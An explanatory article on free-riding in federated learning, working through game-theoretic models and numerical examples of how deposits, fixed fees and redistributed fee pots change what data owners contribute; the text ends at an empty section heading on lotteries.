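# Free-riding in federated learning and fixed participation costs as a remedy

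## What is free-riding in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold separately and do not want to share. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them into a shared model. Free-riding means using the shared model while contributing nothing to it, or less than one would if nobody else contributed. The usual arrangement encourages free-riding because every participant gets the same finished model regardless of how much work it did.

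The data owners form a federation, and each of them is called a worker, though much of the literature uses "client", "agent" or "participant". A worker can be a phone, a bank or a hospital. One proposed remedy for free-riding is a fixed participation cost, a charge for being in the federation that does not depend on how much a worker contributes. It is usually a deposit that the worker pays on joining.

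### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to improve features such as next-word prediction on phone keyboards, where the best training data is what people actually type, including their passwords. Their method, federated averaging, was still the most widely used way to combine workers' updates in 2025, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues).

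A model of this kind is at bottom a long list of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. At the start of a round a central server picks some or all of the workers and sends them the current weights. Each worker runs through its own data in small batches, nudging the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, and returns the adjusted list. The server then averages the lists, giving each worker influence in proportion to the number of examples it trained on:

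w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is the list of weights that worker 1 returns, n₁ is its number of examples, n is the total number of examples for all K workers in the round, and w is the new shared model. If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, their weights count for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the average. The server then sends out w and the next round begins.

The server starts each round of federated learning by sending every participant the same model, because averaging works much better on models trained from the same starting weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a separate set of 600 images. The average did much better than either model alone when the two started from the same weights, but it did badly when they started from different random weights. The common starting point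 also helps a free-rider, who receives the latest shared model before doing any work. The server never sees the data behind an update, and in the basic procedure it has no independent way to count the examples.

Some federations exchange predictions instead of weights. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which workers train privately, then each label the same public set of unlabelled examples. A majority vote decides each example's label, and every worker uses the agreed labels to improve its own model. The combined predictions serve the same purpose as a shared model, and a free-rider can take them just as easily.

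### Many phones or a few hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two types of federation, cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device federation consists of up to ten billion phones or other devices, of which the server might select between 50 and 5,000 for a round. Most devices take part once, if at all, and the server keeps no lasting record of who they are. At least one in twenty typically drops out mid-round because its battery runs low or its wi-fi fails. A cross-silo federation has between two and a hundred members, typically organisations such as banks or hospitals. The server can identify each member, and each may take part in every round.

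Ownership also differs, as Tang and Wong (2021) point out in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. In the cross-device case, one company runs the server and owns the finished model, so it can pay the devices for taking part. In the cross-silo case, the organisations own the model themselves, and the server is only a neutral coordinator with no reason to pay anyone. Any payment to the organisations that contribute most therefore has to come from the other organisations.

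Free-riding causes the most worry in cross-silo federations, partly because the members may be business rivals. A bank that helps to train a fraud detector may be improving the detector of a competitor that contributed far less. Cross-silo members are also easier to charge for taking part. Twenty hospitals under contract can each be billed, whereas charging ten million phones with no lasting identity would require a good deal of extra machinery.

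### The shared model as a public good

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep non-payers out. Tang and Wong illustrate this with a laptop and a radio broadcast. Only one person can use the laptop at a time, and its owner can refuse to lend it. Any number of people can listen to the broadcast, and the station cannot exclude anyone within range. Goods like the broadcast are public goods, which have long attracted free-riders.

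A trained model meets the first condition for a public good, non-rivalry, because one hospital can run its copy without taking anything away from another. Researchers disagree on whether it meets the second, non-excludability. Tang and Wong treat the shared model as impossible to withhold, as do Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) in *Alliance Makes Difference?*. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, treat it as a good from which a federation can exclude people.

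The two camps mostly draw the boundary of the federation in different places. Tang and Wong consider an organisation that belongs to the federation but does no training, and that the other members cannot stop from using the result. Alkarmi and colleagues consider someone who never joined and so gets nothing from other people's data. Both situations can occur in the same federation, and both depend on its designers, who decide who receives the model. Avent and colleagues note that many cross-silo federations would release the final model only to those who took part, and they suggest encrypting it so that only participants hold the key.

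Economists call a good a club good if many people can share it but its owner can keep others out, as with a toll road that has little traffic. Keeping non-members from using the model makes it possible to charge for joining a federation, because hardly anyone will pay if the model is free to download the next day. Exclusion is imperfect, though, because model weights are as easy to copy as the pirated films that draw viewers away from cinemas.

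Restricting access to the model also has a drawback. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) accept that once data exist, society gains most, privacy aside, by letting everyone use them. But they worry that free access discourages companies from collecting more. If a carmaker expects free access to its competitors' driving records, it has less reason to pay people to drive around collecting its own, and the total stock of data shrinks.

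### Four kinds of free-rider

The word "free-rider" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a remedy that stops one can fail to stop another. Suppose twenty hospitals agree to train a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Labelling is the expensive part because a radiologist has to look at each image and record what it shows.

An **outsider** obtains the shared model without registering or paying. A private clinic that never joined the consortium might get a copy from a software contractor who worked for one of the members. Membership charges cannot prevent this because the clinic is not a member, so the consortium has to control access to the model file with encryption, licences and limits on who holds copies.

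A **passive worker** is a registered worker that submits nothing and still receives the model. For example, one of the twenty hospitals signs the agreement, does no training, and downloads the result at the end. Chen and colleagues build their analysis on this possibility. In their setup, each organisation chooses how many training rounds to join, from none to all, and every organisation receives the same final model. The server can easily tell when a worker has submitted nothing, at least when it knows its members by name. The consortium can then refuse the model to a hospital that has sent nothing, or make it pay.

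A **pretender** submits a contribution without doing the work behind it. Once the consortium penalises members for submitting nothing, a lazy hospital has a reason to send back the weights it has just received with a little random noise added. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) lists this among several known tricks. In a federation that exchanges predictions, a pretender can make up labels. Requiring every member to submit an update doesn't stop pretenders, because they comply with the rule. The consortium needs some test of the work, and the test will sometimes be wrong.

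An **under-contributor** does real work, but less than it would do alone. Suppose a hospital would label 8,000 X-rays to build its own model, but labels only 1,000 in the consortium because it expects the other nineteen hospitals to supply the rest. Its updates are genuine, so a test for fake updates will pass them. A reward that grows with its contribution, either money or a better model, might persuade it to label more.

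Under-contribution is the hardest of the four to identify, because it is measured against what a worker would have done alone. That depends on the worker's costs, which only the worker knows. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a worker can exploit this by overstating its cost per example. The server then reasonably expects only a small contribution, and the worker escapes any penalty.

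A small contribution is not in itself a sign of free-riding. A rural hospital with 300 X-rays that trains on all 300 is doing everything it can. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) suggests that some free-riding may even be worth tolerating in cross-silo federations, if it lets institutions with more diverse data keep their access to the model. Free-riders also differ from saboteurs, who send harmful updates to spoil the model, because free-riders want a good model but want others to produce it. For this reason, Bornstein and colleagues leave saboteurs out of their analysis, as does most work on incentives.

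The damage free-riders do varies. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, training usually still settles on a usable model, but a worse one. Free-riding can also increase the burden on everyone else. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), where workers hold different kinds of data, some free-ride while others overspend, and the total cost can far exceed that of full cooperation.

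### Four terms from game theory

Most of the research models a federation as a game among self-interested workers. A worker's payoff is u = a − c + p, where a is the value the worker gets from the model it receives, c is the cost of its contribution, and p is any payment under the federation's rules (negative when the worker pays in). Economists call such rules a mechanism and judge mechanisms by a few standard properties.

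A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no worker gains by changing its own choice alone. If none of the twenty hospitals contributes, and for each of them the effort of contributing alone would outweigh the value of the resulting model, then contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium, even though all twenty would do better by working together.

**Individual rationality** means that joining leaves a worker no worse off than training alone. Alkarmi and colleagues insist on this comparison because some earlier work required only a non-negative payoff, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a hospital would earn $50,000 after costs from its own model and $80,000 after costs from the consortium's. With a joining charge of $20,000, it would keep $60,000 and should still join. With a charge of $60,000, it would keep $20,000, which is more than zero but much less than it would earn alone.

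**Incentive compatibility** means that honest work is each worker's best choice under the rules. Researchers differ in how strictly they use the term. Witt and colleagues aim for a system whose most profitable equilibrium has everyone working hard and reporting truthfully, though other, less profitable equilibria may exist. Bornstein and colleagues, who are concerned with workers lying about their costs, set a stricter standard, under which telling the truth must be a worker's best option whatever the others do.

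**Budget balance** means that payments from workers cover payments to workers. In the strict form, the two sums are equal. In the weak form, workers may pay in more than they receive, and the federation keeps or destroys the surplus. Budget balance matters more for a cross-silo federation than for most others because there is no outside sponsor to cover a deficit.

Economists have shown that when each member alone knows how much they value a public good, no mechanism can always guarantee voluntary participation, a balanced budget, truthful reporting and the greatest total benefit together. Designers of federations therefore have to choose which of these to give up.

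### Deposits and smart contracts

A deposit, or stake, is money that a worker locks up on joining. Depending on the federation's rules, the worker may get it back, other workers may receive it, or the worker may lose all or part of it after a breach. Losing it after a breach is called forfeiture, or "slashing" in cryptocurrency. The worker does not get an ordinary entry fee back.

Avent and colleagues raised the idea of a deposit in 2019 to deter workers from dropping out, rather than from free-riding. Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the workers' updates. The method becomes much more complicated when it has to handle workers who drop out partway through. If every worker staked cryptocurrency and lost money by dropping out, designers could avoid most of that complexity.

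Someone has to hold the deposits, but members who compete with one another may not trust any one member to do it. Witt and colleagues warn that whoever runs a central server could shut workers out at will or withhold their rewards. A bank or a law firm could hold the deposits instead. Many proposals use a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers share so that no single party can quietly alter it. The contract receives the deposits and pays them out by rules that everyone could read before joining. In an example from Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, a contract divides 100 tokens among the workers whose updates raised the model's accuracy by at least two per cent, in proportion to their improvements.

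Blockchains are poorly suited to running the training itself. Every computer in the network repeats every calculation and stores all the data, which becomes very expensive when a common image-recognition model has more than 23 million weights. On public platforms such as Ethereum, the data are also visible to everyone by default, which conflicts with the privacy people want from federated learning. The contract also cannot inspect a hospital's archive to check whether a radiologist labelled the X-rays. In the example of the 100 tokens, someone still has to measure the gain in accuracy before the contract can pay anybody.

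## Why does it pay a worker to contribute little or nothing?

A worker bears the whole cost of each sample it contributes, but every member of the federation benefits from the improvement. The worker also benefits from other workers' samples at no cost to itself, so the more they supply, the less reason it has to contribute. Bornstein and colleagues reduce this to a calculation that requires nothing more advanced than a square root.

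### A worker on its own

A worker that trains alone on m samples has a loss of

loss = K/m + c·m

and wants to make that loss as small as possible. The term K/m is the cost of the model's errors, which falls quickly with the first samples and slowly after that. The term c·m is the cost of the data, where c covers collecting, labelling and processing one sample. K is a fixed number, larger for harder tasks and noisier data. (It has nothing to do here with the number of workers.)

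Take K = 10,000 and c = 1. With 50 samples the errors cost 200 and the data 50, a loss of 250. With 200 samples the errors cost 50 and the data 200, which is 250 again. The best choice is 100 samples, where the errors and the data cost 100 each and the loss is 200. The hundredth sample cuts the cost of errors by slightly more than 1 and the next one by slightly less, so the worker stops there. In general it stops where the slope of the error term, K/m², equals c, which gives

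m* = √(K/c)

The term K/m comes from a standard mathematical guarantee about how training converges. One part of the guarantee shrinks with more rounds of training and another with more data. Bornstein and colleagues keep only the second, since the worker chooses how much data to contribute. The guarantee sets an upper limit on error, so a real model's error may be lower. The general pattern, that each extra sample helps less than the last, is better supported than the exact numbers. Karimireddy and colleagues use a different curve, on which the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, and find the same free-riding.

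### The same worker in a federation

In a federation the model trains on everyone's data. The cost of errors now depends on the total, M, while the worker still pays only for its own m:

loss = K/M + c·m

If the other workers supply S samples between them, a worker that contributes m samples brings the total M to m + S. The worker adds samples until the next one is no longer worth its cost, and that point depends only on the total. It therefore still wants a total of m*, so its best reply is to contribute m* − S samples, or none if the others already supply m* or more.

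With the same numbers, a worker adds 70 samples if the others supply 30, 5 if they supply 95, and none if they supply 100 or more. The under-contributor and the passive worker make the same calculation with different values of S.

In this model, a worker contributes more when the others contribute less, but real organisations may react differently. Karimireddy and colleagues cite a computational study of collaborative governance in which merely suspecting that others are free-riding makes people less willing to contribute. If organisations behave like that, contributions could fall below what the model predicts.

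### Ten identical workers

Suppose ten workers, each with K = 10,000 and c = 1, form a federation. Alone, each would use 100 samples and have a loss of 200. At any Nash equilibrium the ten workers supply 100 samples in total, because some worker would gain by adding samples if the total were lower, and every contributor would gain by cutting back if it were higher. The shared model is therefore no better than the one each worker could have trained alone.

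The model does not specify how the workers split the 100. If one worker supplies them all, its loss is 200, the same as if it had never joined, and the other nine have a loss of 100 each. If each supplies 10, everyone's loss is 110. No worker is worse off than it would be alone, so even a federation full of free-riders gives its members no reason to leave. But members benefit only by sharing the contributions needed to train one mediocre model.

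The ten workers could do much better, because each extra sample improves all ten models. The group as a whole should add samples until 10·K/M² equals c, which happens at a total of about 316, or 32 each. Everyone's loss then falls to about 63.

Workers will not keep to this arrangement unless a rule enforces it. A worker that stops contributing saves 32 in data costs, and its error cost rises by only about 3.5 because the other nine still supply 285 samples. Its total loss falls from 63 to 35. The error cost of each of the other nine also rises by about 3.5, so the worker that quits bears a tenth of the damage it causes.

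If the ten workers now reconsider one at a time, each of the first six drops to zero because the others already supply more than 100 samples. The remaining three supply 95 samples, so the seventh cuts its contribution from 32 to 5. The total is then 100, and the last three have no reason to change.

| What the ten workers do | Total samples | Cost of errors, per worker | Loss per worker | Sum of losses |
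|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 each, not pooled | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| One supplies everything | 100 | 100 | 200 for one, 100 for nine | 1,100 |
| Each supplies 10 | 100 | 100 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Each supplies 32 (joint optimum) | 316 | 32 | 63 | 632 |
| Each supplies 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 110 | 1,100 |

In the last row of the table, every worker contributes as much data as it would have used alone, which is the target of Bornstein and colleagues' penalty scheme. The errors cost a tenth of what they cost under free-riding, but the workers spend so much more on data that their losses still total 1,100. The two totals are equal for any number of identical workers in this model. Whether the extra 900 samples are worth collecting therefore depends on how much they benefit people outside the federation, such as patients whose scans the model reads. Karimireddy and colleagues argue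 for collecting as much data as possible to benefit those people.

Economists use the term "social dilemma" for a gap between each member's interests and those of the group. *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) proves that such a dilemma arises in cross-silo federations.

### Only the cheapest worker contributes

In practice, workers have different costs. Karimireddy and colleagues give each worker its own cost per sample. Once there is enough data for the model to be of any use, accuracy can follow any curve that rises with more data at a diminishing rate. Every worker receives a model trained on everyone's data. The researchers prove that at equilibrium only the worker with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes exactly what it would have collected alone. They call this catastrophic free-riding.

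The proof uses the stopping rule, which gives a worker with a lower cost per sample a higher stopping point. Once the worker with the lowest cost reaches its stopping point, another sample is worth less than it would cost that worker, and therefore less than it would cost anyone else. Suppose one of the ten workers can label a sample for 0.81 while the others still pay 1. That worker would stop at 111 samples and the others at 100. It supplies all 111 and has a loss of 180, while the other nine contribute nothing and have a loss of 90 each.

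The theorem quantifies the loss that Karimireddy and colleagues fear among carmakers. Suppose a law makes ten identical companies share their driving data, and each would otherwise have driven a million miles. Each still has about a million miles of data, but together they drive one million miles instead of ten million.

They also conclude that a problem too expensive for any single worker stays unsolved in an ordinary federation, which would defeat one of the main reasons for having one. This is right if no worker expects another to start, but their assumptions also allow a better outcome. Suppose a model trained on M samples is worth 1,000 − 20,000/√M to each worker, or nothing if that is negative, and a sample costs 0.64. A worker's best attempt alone would take 625 samples, which cost 400 and produce a model worth only 200, so it doesn't try. If ten workers supply 62.5 samples each, each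 pays 40 for a model worth 200. A worker that withdrew would save 40 but lose about 43 in model value, so it stays. Without sharing rules, the federation can therefore end up with either no model or a useful one, depending on what the workers expect of each other.

The theorem assumes that a worker's samples all cost the same, that all workers draw data from the same source, and that every worker receives the full model. A federation can change the last condition through its rules, for instance by giving small contributors a worse model, as Karimireddy and colleagues propose. The other two depend on the workers' circumstances.

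### Rising costs and costs already paid

A constant cost per sample is a reasonable assumption for some workers. Bornstein and colleagues are thinking of sensors, whose power costs are steady, and Karimireddy and colleagues of staff or crowd workers paid by the hour to label data. For other workers, each additional sample will cost more because they start with the easy cases.

Suppose each of the ten workers can collect its first samples for almost nothing, and the cost of each further sample rises steadily, reaching 1 at the hundredth. Alone, each would still stop at 100. In a federation, each supplies about 22, for a total of 215. This is more than double the 100 samples collected in the constant-cost case, but less than half of the 464 that would be best for the group. Every worker now contributes because its first samples cost so little. Workers therefore still contribute too little when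 costs rise, but the finding that only one contributes depends on constant costs.

Many organisations also hold data they have already paid for. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) places the free-riding problem at the stage when participants decide how much data to collect. A hospital with ten years of diagnosed X-rays has already collected its data and doesn't need to label it again, so c covers only computing, cleaning up files and the risk to patients' privacy. Free-riding should be mild in a federation built on old archives and worse in one that needs fresh labels every year.

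### Workers with different data

The basic model assumes that all samples are equally useful, whoever supplies them. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* tests this assumption on handwriting. The experiments trained models on mixtures of two people's handwritten characters, repeating each test 100 times. For a training set of a given size, the model read the first person's writing better when more of the set came from that person. A similar test used text from Shakespeare, with Hamlet and Iago as the two workers.

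Free-riding is less attractive when other workers' data is less useful to a worker than its own. Alkarmi and colleagues represent this with a relevance weight for each pair of workers, which is 1 for a worker's own samples and lower for samples that are less useful to it. In the ten-worker example, if someone else's sample is worth half as much as one's own, each worker supplies about 18 samples at equilibrium, up from 10 in the even split. If it is worth a tenth as much, each supplies about 53.

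The models get no better, though. When samples from others count half as much as its own, a worker's 18 samples and the 164 from the others are together worth 100 samples to it, and it stops contributing there. Its loss from errors is still 100, the same as if it had trained alone. Its total loss is 118, compared with 85 if every worker contributed 43 samples, the best number for the group. Differences in data make workers contribute more, but they also make the federation less useful to them.

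Differences in workers' data can also mean that free-riding leaves much more work for the others. The same study of differing data has an example with two workers, which can be adapted to hospitals. Suppose one hospital treats mostly adults and the other mostly children, and only 2 per cent of patients at each belong to the other group. Each needs a model that handles both groups, and one labelled scan from each group is enough. If each hospital labels a single scan, there is a 96 per cent chance that they cover both groups. If the children's hospital contributes nothing, the adult hospital has to label about 50 scans on average before it finds one of a child. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the children's hospital already gets the model it wants and the adult hospital cannot get a model that handles both groups with less labelling.

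In that example the two hospitals could also have settled on the efficient arrangement, but sometimes no efficient equilibrium exists. The researchers construct a case in which one worker is content with any model at all, but holds data that would settle a question for the other. The first worker contributes nothing at any equilibrium, so the other has to check a long list of cases itself. The extra work grows slowly but without limit as the required accuracy rises.

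In another of their examples, three workers never settle. Whenever two of them contribute, one can stop and still meet its own target. That leaves the third worker short of its target, so it starts contributing, and then another one stops.

These examples assume that each worker wants to reach a fixed level of accuracy and gets nothing from exceeding it. This makes the swings sharper than if each worker valued every small improvement.

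### Workers that compete

Unlike the workers considered so far, rival companies mind if the others benefit. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models two firms whose products improve as their models train on more data. The firms first decide whether to form a federation, which needs the consent of both, then choose how much data to contribute, and finally set their prices. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how easily customers can switch between the two products, with 0 for unrelated products and 1 for perfect substitutes.

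Once the firms have formed a federation, both contribute all their data. A firm that contributes more helps its rival, but the gain from selling a better product at a higher price outweighs the harm. However, Meng and colleagues put no cost on data, whereas cost drives free-riding in the basic model. By "free-riding" they mean that the firm with less data benefits from its rival's larger store, even though it holds nothing back.

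The difficulty comes earlier, when the firms decide whether to federate at all. The firm with less data always gains from joining. The firm with more data gains only if

(rival's gain in quality) / (its own gain in quality) < (2 − γ²)/γ

The right-hand side falls from infinity to 1 as the products become closer substitutes. In one of Meng and colleagues' test cases, quality grows with the square root of the amount of data, and the smaller firm has 10 units. If the larger firm has 100 units, pooling raises its quality by about 0.5 and the smaller firm's by 7.3. The smaller firm's gain is then 15 times the larger firm's, and the larger firm will join only if γ is below about 0.13, which means the two firms hardly compete. If the larger firm has 30 units, the ratio is 3.7 and it will join if γ is below about 0.48.

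The smaller firm can offer to pay the larger one to join, which works at intermediate levels of competition. When the products are nearly interchangeable, the larger firm loses more than the smaller one gains, so no payment the smaller firm could afford would be enough. Customers also lose out, because in this model they are better off whenever the federation forms.

*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) studies firms that, like search engines, compete on the quality of their models instead of on price. The firms exchange data directly, without federated learning, but the conflict is the same. In the paper's model, a firm's profit is its market share times its precision, the chance that a visiting customer buys. In the simplest version, market share is proportional to precision.

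Suppose a large firm's model has a precision of 0.8 and a small firm's has 0.4. The large firm has two-thirds of the market and a profit of 0.53, and the small one has a profit of 0.13. If they pool all their data and both reach 0.85, they split the market evenly and earn 0.425 each. Total profit rises from 0.67 to 0.85, but the large firm's profit falls by a fifth even though its model is better.

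The loss comes from giving both firms the same model. If the large firm received all the data and the small one only enough to reach 0.425, their market shares would not change and both firms' profits would rise by about 6 per cent. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that firms in their model can always find an exchange that leaves all of them better off. Standard federated learning rules out such exchanges because everyone receives the same model.

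Like Meng and colleagues, *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023) uses a market model and finds that two firms have more reason to collaborate when their products are less alike. It also finds that collaboration is more attractive when the learning task is harder. Colin-Mourre and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested their scheme on data from a hotel recommendation system, where firms also gained more when they began with similar amounts of data.

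### Workers that adjust as they train

The models above describe the contributions workers settle on, assuming that each can see what the others will do. In Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian's (2026) *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, workers instead adjust their contributions during training. In each round, a worker sends the server its updated weights and the number of samples it will use in the next round. It raises or lowers that number slightly, whichever improves its own payoff given what the others did. Under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, the distance between the contributions and that equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

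In one experiment, five simulated workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, each with 6,000 to 18,000 samples available. Three raised their contributions to the maximum within about 1,000 rounds, and the other two dropped to zero. The free-riding here has a different cause than in the ten-worker example. Maleki and colleagues gave the workers payoffs that rise linearly with the amount of data, so samples from others never make a worker's own less valuable. A worker contributes everything if its samples are worth more to it than they cost, and nothing otherwise. The two that dropped to zero would have contributed nothing alone either, but under the standard rules they still receive the model.

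In another experiment, the five workers were direct rivals. Each worker's payoff rose with the total amount of data at a diminishing rate, as in the basic model, but every gain to one worker counted as a loss to the others. By about round 1,400, three workers, including the one with the most data, were contributing nothing. The federation ended up with 28,000 of the 60,000 samples its members could have supplied.

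Maleki and colleagues chose these payoffs, so their experiments show how self-interested workers would respond to given incentives but not what incentives real companies have. They also point out that workers in their system choose only how many samples to use, which leaves out differences in sample quality.

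## What does a fixed participation cost change, and what does it leave unchanged?

A fixed participation cost changes which workers join a federation, but on its own it doesn't change how much data each one contributes. A worker decides how much to contribute by comparing the cost and benefit of one more sample, and a fixed charge affects neither. The charge influences contributions only if the federation redistributes the money to workers who contribute. Witt and colleagues designed a system that does this, with the fixed cost as a separate term in each worker's profit.

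### The fixed cost in a worker's profit

In their system, each worker registers with a smart contract, stakes a deposit, and then labels a shared set of public examples. A worker tries to maximise

expected profit = U(improved model) + U(reward − [cost of work + fixed cost])

U is how much a worker values something, which can differ between workers. The improved model is the worker's own model after it has learned from everyone's labels. The reward is the money the contract pays the worker for its labels, based on how well they match other workers' labels. The cost of work rises with effort, which covers the data, the training time and the quality of the model. Witt and colleagues add the fixed cost to offset free-riding by workers that register, do nothing, and still get the improved model.

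The fixed cost is the worker's deposit before training minus its deposit afterwards. A passive worker that stakes $100 and submits nothing gets nothing back, so its fixed cost is $100.

For an active worker, the difference between stake and payout depends on the reward. The contract pays contributors from the deposits, and those who contribute more than average get back more than they staked. If a worker stakes $100, the difference is minus $20 when it receives $120 and $30 when it receives $70. The cost is therefore fixed only for passive workers. Using the difference for an active worker would also count its reward twice, because the equation has a separate reward term. The totals are correct if every worker's fixed cost is the full $100 and the $120 or $70 is its reward.

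Written this way, the $100 appears in the worker's profit whether it works or stays passive, so it cancels out when the worker compares the two. The reward gives the worker a reason to work, and the deposits matter because they pay for the reward.

Witt and colleagues then assume, for simplicity, that the fixed cost equals the value of the improved model, so a passive worker's profit is zero and an active worker's is its reward minus its cost of work. They do not derive this equality, and it is unlikely to hold for every worker. All workers stake the same amount, but a hospital with few scans usually gains more from a shared model than one with many. If the stake is $100 and the model is worth $150 to a hospital, the hospital can do no work and still come out $50 ahead.

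Their experiments don't test the fixed cost either. All ten simulated workers submitted labels in every run, so none was passive, and the researchers left the cost of work out of the calculations.

### A fee that the federation keeps

The ten-worker example shows what a fee does when nobody gets it back. With a fee F, a worker's loss is

loss = K/M + c·m + F

where M is the total number of samples and m is the worker's own contribution. F raises the loss by the same amount at every value of m, so the value of m with the lowest loss does not move. If the other workers supply 95 samples, the worker adds 5, whether the fee is 0, 50 or 90.

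The fee does affect whether a worker joins. Each worker has a loss of 200 when training alone, so it will join only if its loss in the federation, including the fee, is at most 200. Suppose one of ten workers supplies all 100 samples. The other nine each have a loss of 100 before the fee, so they will accept a fee of up to 100. The contributor already has a loss of 200, so it gains nothing from the federation and leaves at any positive fee. One of the nine then has to supply the 100 samples, and it has the same reason to leave.

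More generally, when the workers supply 100 samples between them, a worker that supplies m of them will accept a fee of up to 100 − m, so a worker that contributes more is willing to pay less. If all ten supply 10 samples each, each will accept a fee of up to 90. The federation could then collect 900 in fees without improving its model.

Differences in cost make this worse. If one worker in the example has a lower cost than the rest, it supplies all the data and is no better off than if it trained alone, while the others would pay up to 110 to stay. A plain fee therefore drives out the only worker supplying data.

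A two-part tariff combines a lump-sum charge for the right to buy something with a price for each unit. Oi (1971), in *A Disneyland Dilemma*, gives the examples of country clubs, rented copying machines and some public utilities, and asks whether the owner of Disneyland should charge for entry or for the rides. Hsu and Kiefer's *Perfect Price Discrimination is not So Perfect* summarises Oi's answer, which is that the owner earns most by charging for each ride only what it costs to provide and setting the entry charge equal to the visitor's entire gain from the visit. Visitors then take as many rides as they would in a competitive market, because the entry charge does not affect the price of the next ride.

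A federation can charge members a fixed fee to join and then let them use the model freely, much as Disneyland can charge for entry but not for each ride. This makes sense because running another copy of a finished model costs almost nothing. A high entry fee at Disneyland keeps away the visitors who care least about the rides, but in a federation that keeps the fees it collects, the members who contributed most to the model leave first.

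### Sharing the fees among contributors

Now suppose that the federation collects F from each of its n workers and divides the whole pot, nF, in proportion to the number of samples each one supplied. A worker's loss becomes

loss = K/M + c·m + F − nF·(m/M)

An extra sample now benefits the worker in two ways. It reduces the cost of errors by K/M², as before, and it increases the worker's share of the pot. If the others supply S samples, the second gain is nF·S/M² per sample. The worker keeps adding samples until the two gains together equal c.

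The best total for the ten workers is about 316 samples. At that point one more sample is worth 0.1 to the worker that supplies it and 0.9 to the other nine together, which adds up to its cost of 1. A worker left to itself ignores the 0.9. If the pot pays it 0.9 for the extra sample, it will take the benefit to the others into account. Working through the equation, this happens when

F = c·(M/n)

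The fixed participation cost equals the cost of each worker's share of the data, about 31.6. If everyone contributes equally, each worker pays 31.6 and gets 31.6 back.

The scheme works only if no worker gains by doing something else. Suppose nine workers each supply 31.6 samples and the tenth considers its options:

| Samples the tenth worker supplies | Cost of errors | Cost of data | Fee | Share of the pot | Loss |
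|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 32.8 | 20 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 63.7 |
| 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 50 | 29.9 | 50 | 31.6 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

With the fee, contributing its share is the worker's best choice, so the joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Without the fee, the worker could have cut its loss to 35 by contributing nothing. The fee removes that advantage because a worker that stops contributing saves 31.6 in data costs but loses a refund of 31.6 and gets a slightly worse model. The incentive is weak, however, because a worker that supplies 20 samples is only about 0.4 worse off than if it supplied its full share, so a small private inconvenience could make it cut back.

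With no fee, the workers could divide the 100 samples in any way, but with the shared pot, identical workers have only one equilibrium. A worker that supplies nothing would gain more from its first sample than the contributors gain from their last, so it would start contributing. If nobody contributed, a worker could win the whole pot by supplying a single sample.

Workers also compete for the pot of fees, so if the fee is too large, they collect data mainly to win money from one another.

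| Fee per worker | Total samples at equilibrium | Loss per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 (if shared equally) |
| 10 | 155 | 80 |
| 31.6 | 316 | 63 |
| 50 | 471 | 68 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 194 | 1,750 | 181 |

A fee of 110 makes each worker contribute the 100 samples it would have used alone. A fee of 194 satisfies the assumption of Witt and colleagues because it equals the whole gain a passive worker would get from the model. At that fee, the workers would collect more than five times as much data as is best for the group and would be hardly better off than if each trained alone. Witt and colleagues do not pay by the sample, so these figures do not predict how their system would behave. But they show that a fee smaller than the model's full value is enough if it makes contributing more attractive than paying and doing nothing.

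Sharing the pot also solves the problem of the cheapest worker. When the fee is 31.6 and one worker pays only 0.81 per sample, that worker supplies about 88 samples and the others about 26 each. The cheap worker earns more from the pot than it pays in, and its loss falls from 180 to 47. The ten workers' total loss is 616, compared with 990 without a fee. The lowest possible total is 569, which would require the cheap worker to do all the labelling.

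This illustration assumes that the federation can measure contributions. In ordinary federated averaging, where the server cannot count the samples, a pretender that did no work but claimed 32 samples would get its fee back and have a loss of 35, as if there were no fee. If it claimed 1,000 samples, it would collect about 246 from the pot and make a profit. A false claim can earn a worker money only if there is a pot, and lying can then pay better than working, so a federation that shares out its fees needs a better test of contributions than one that doesn't.

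### Lotteries for public goods

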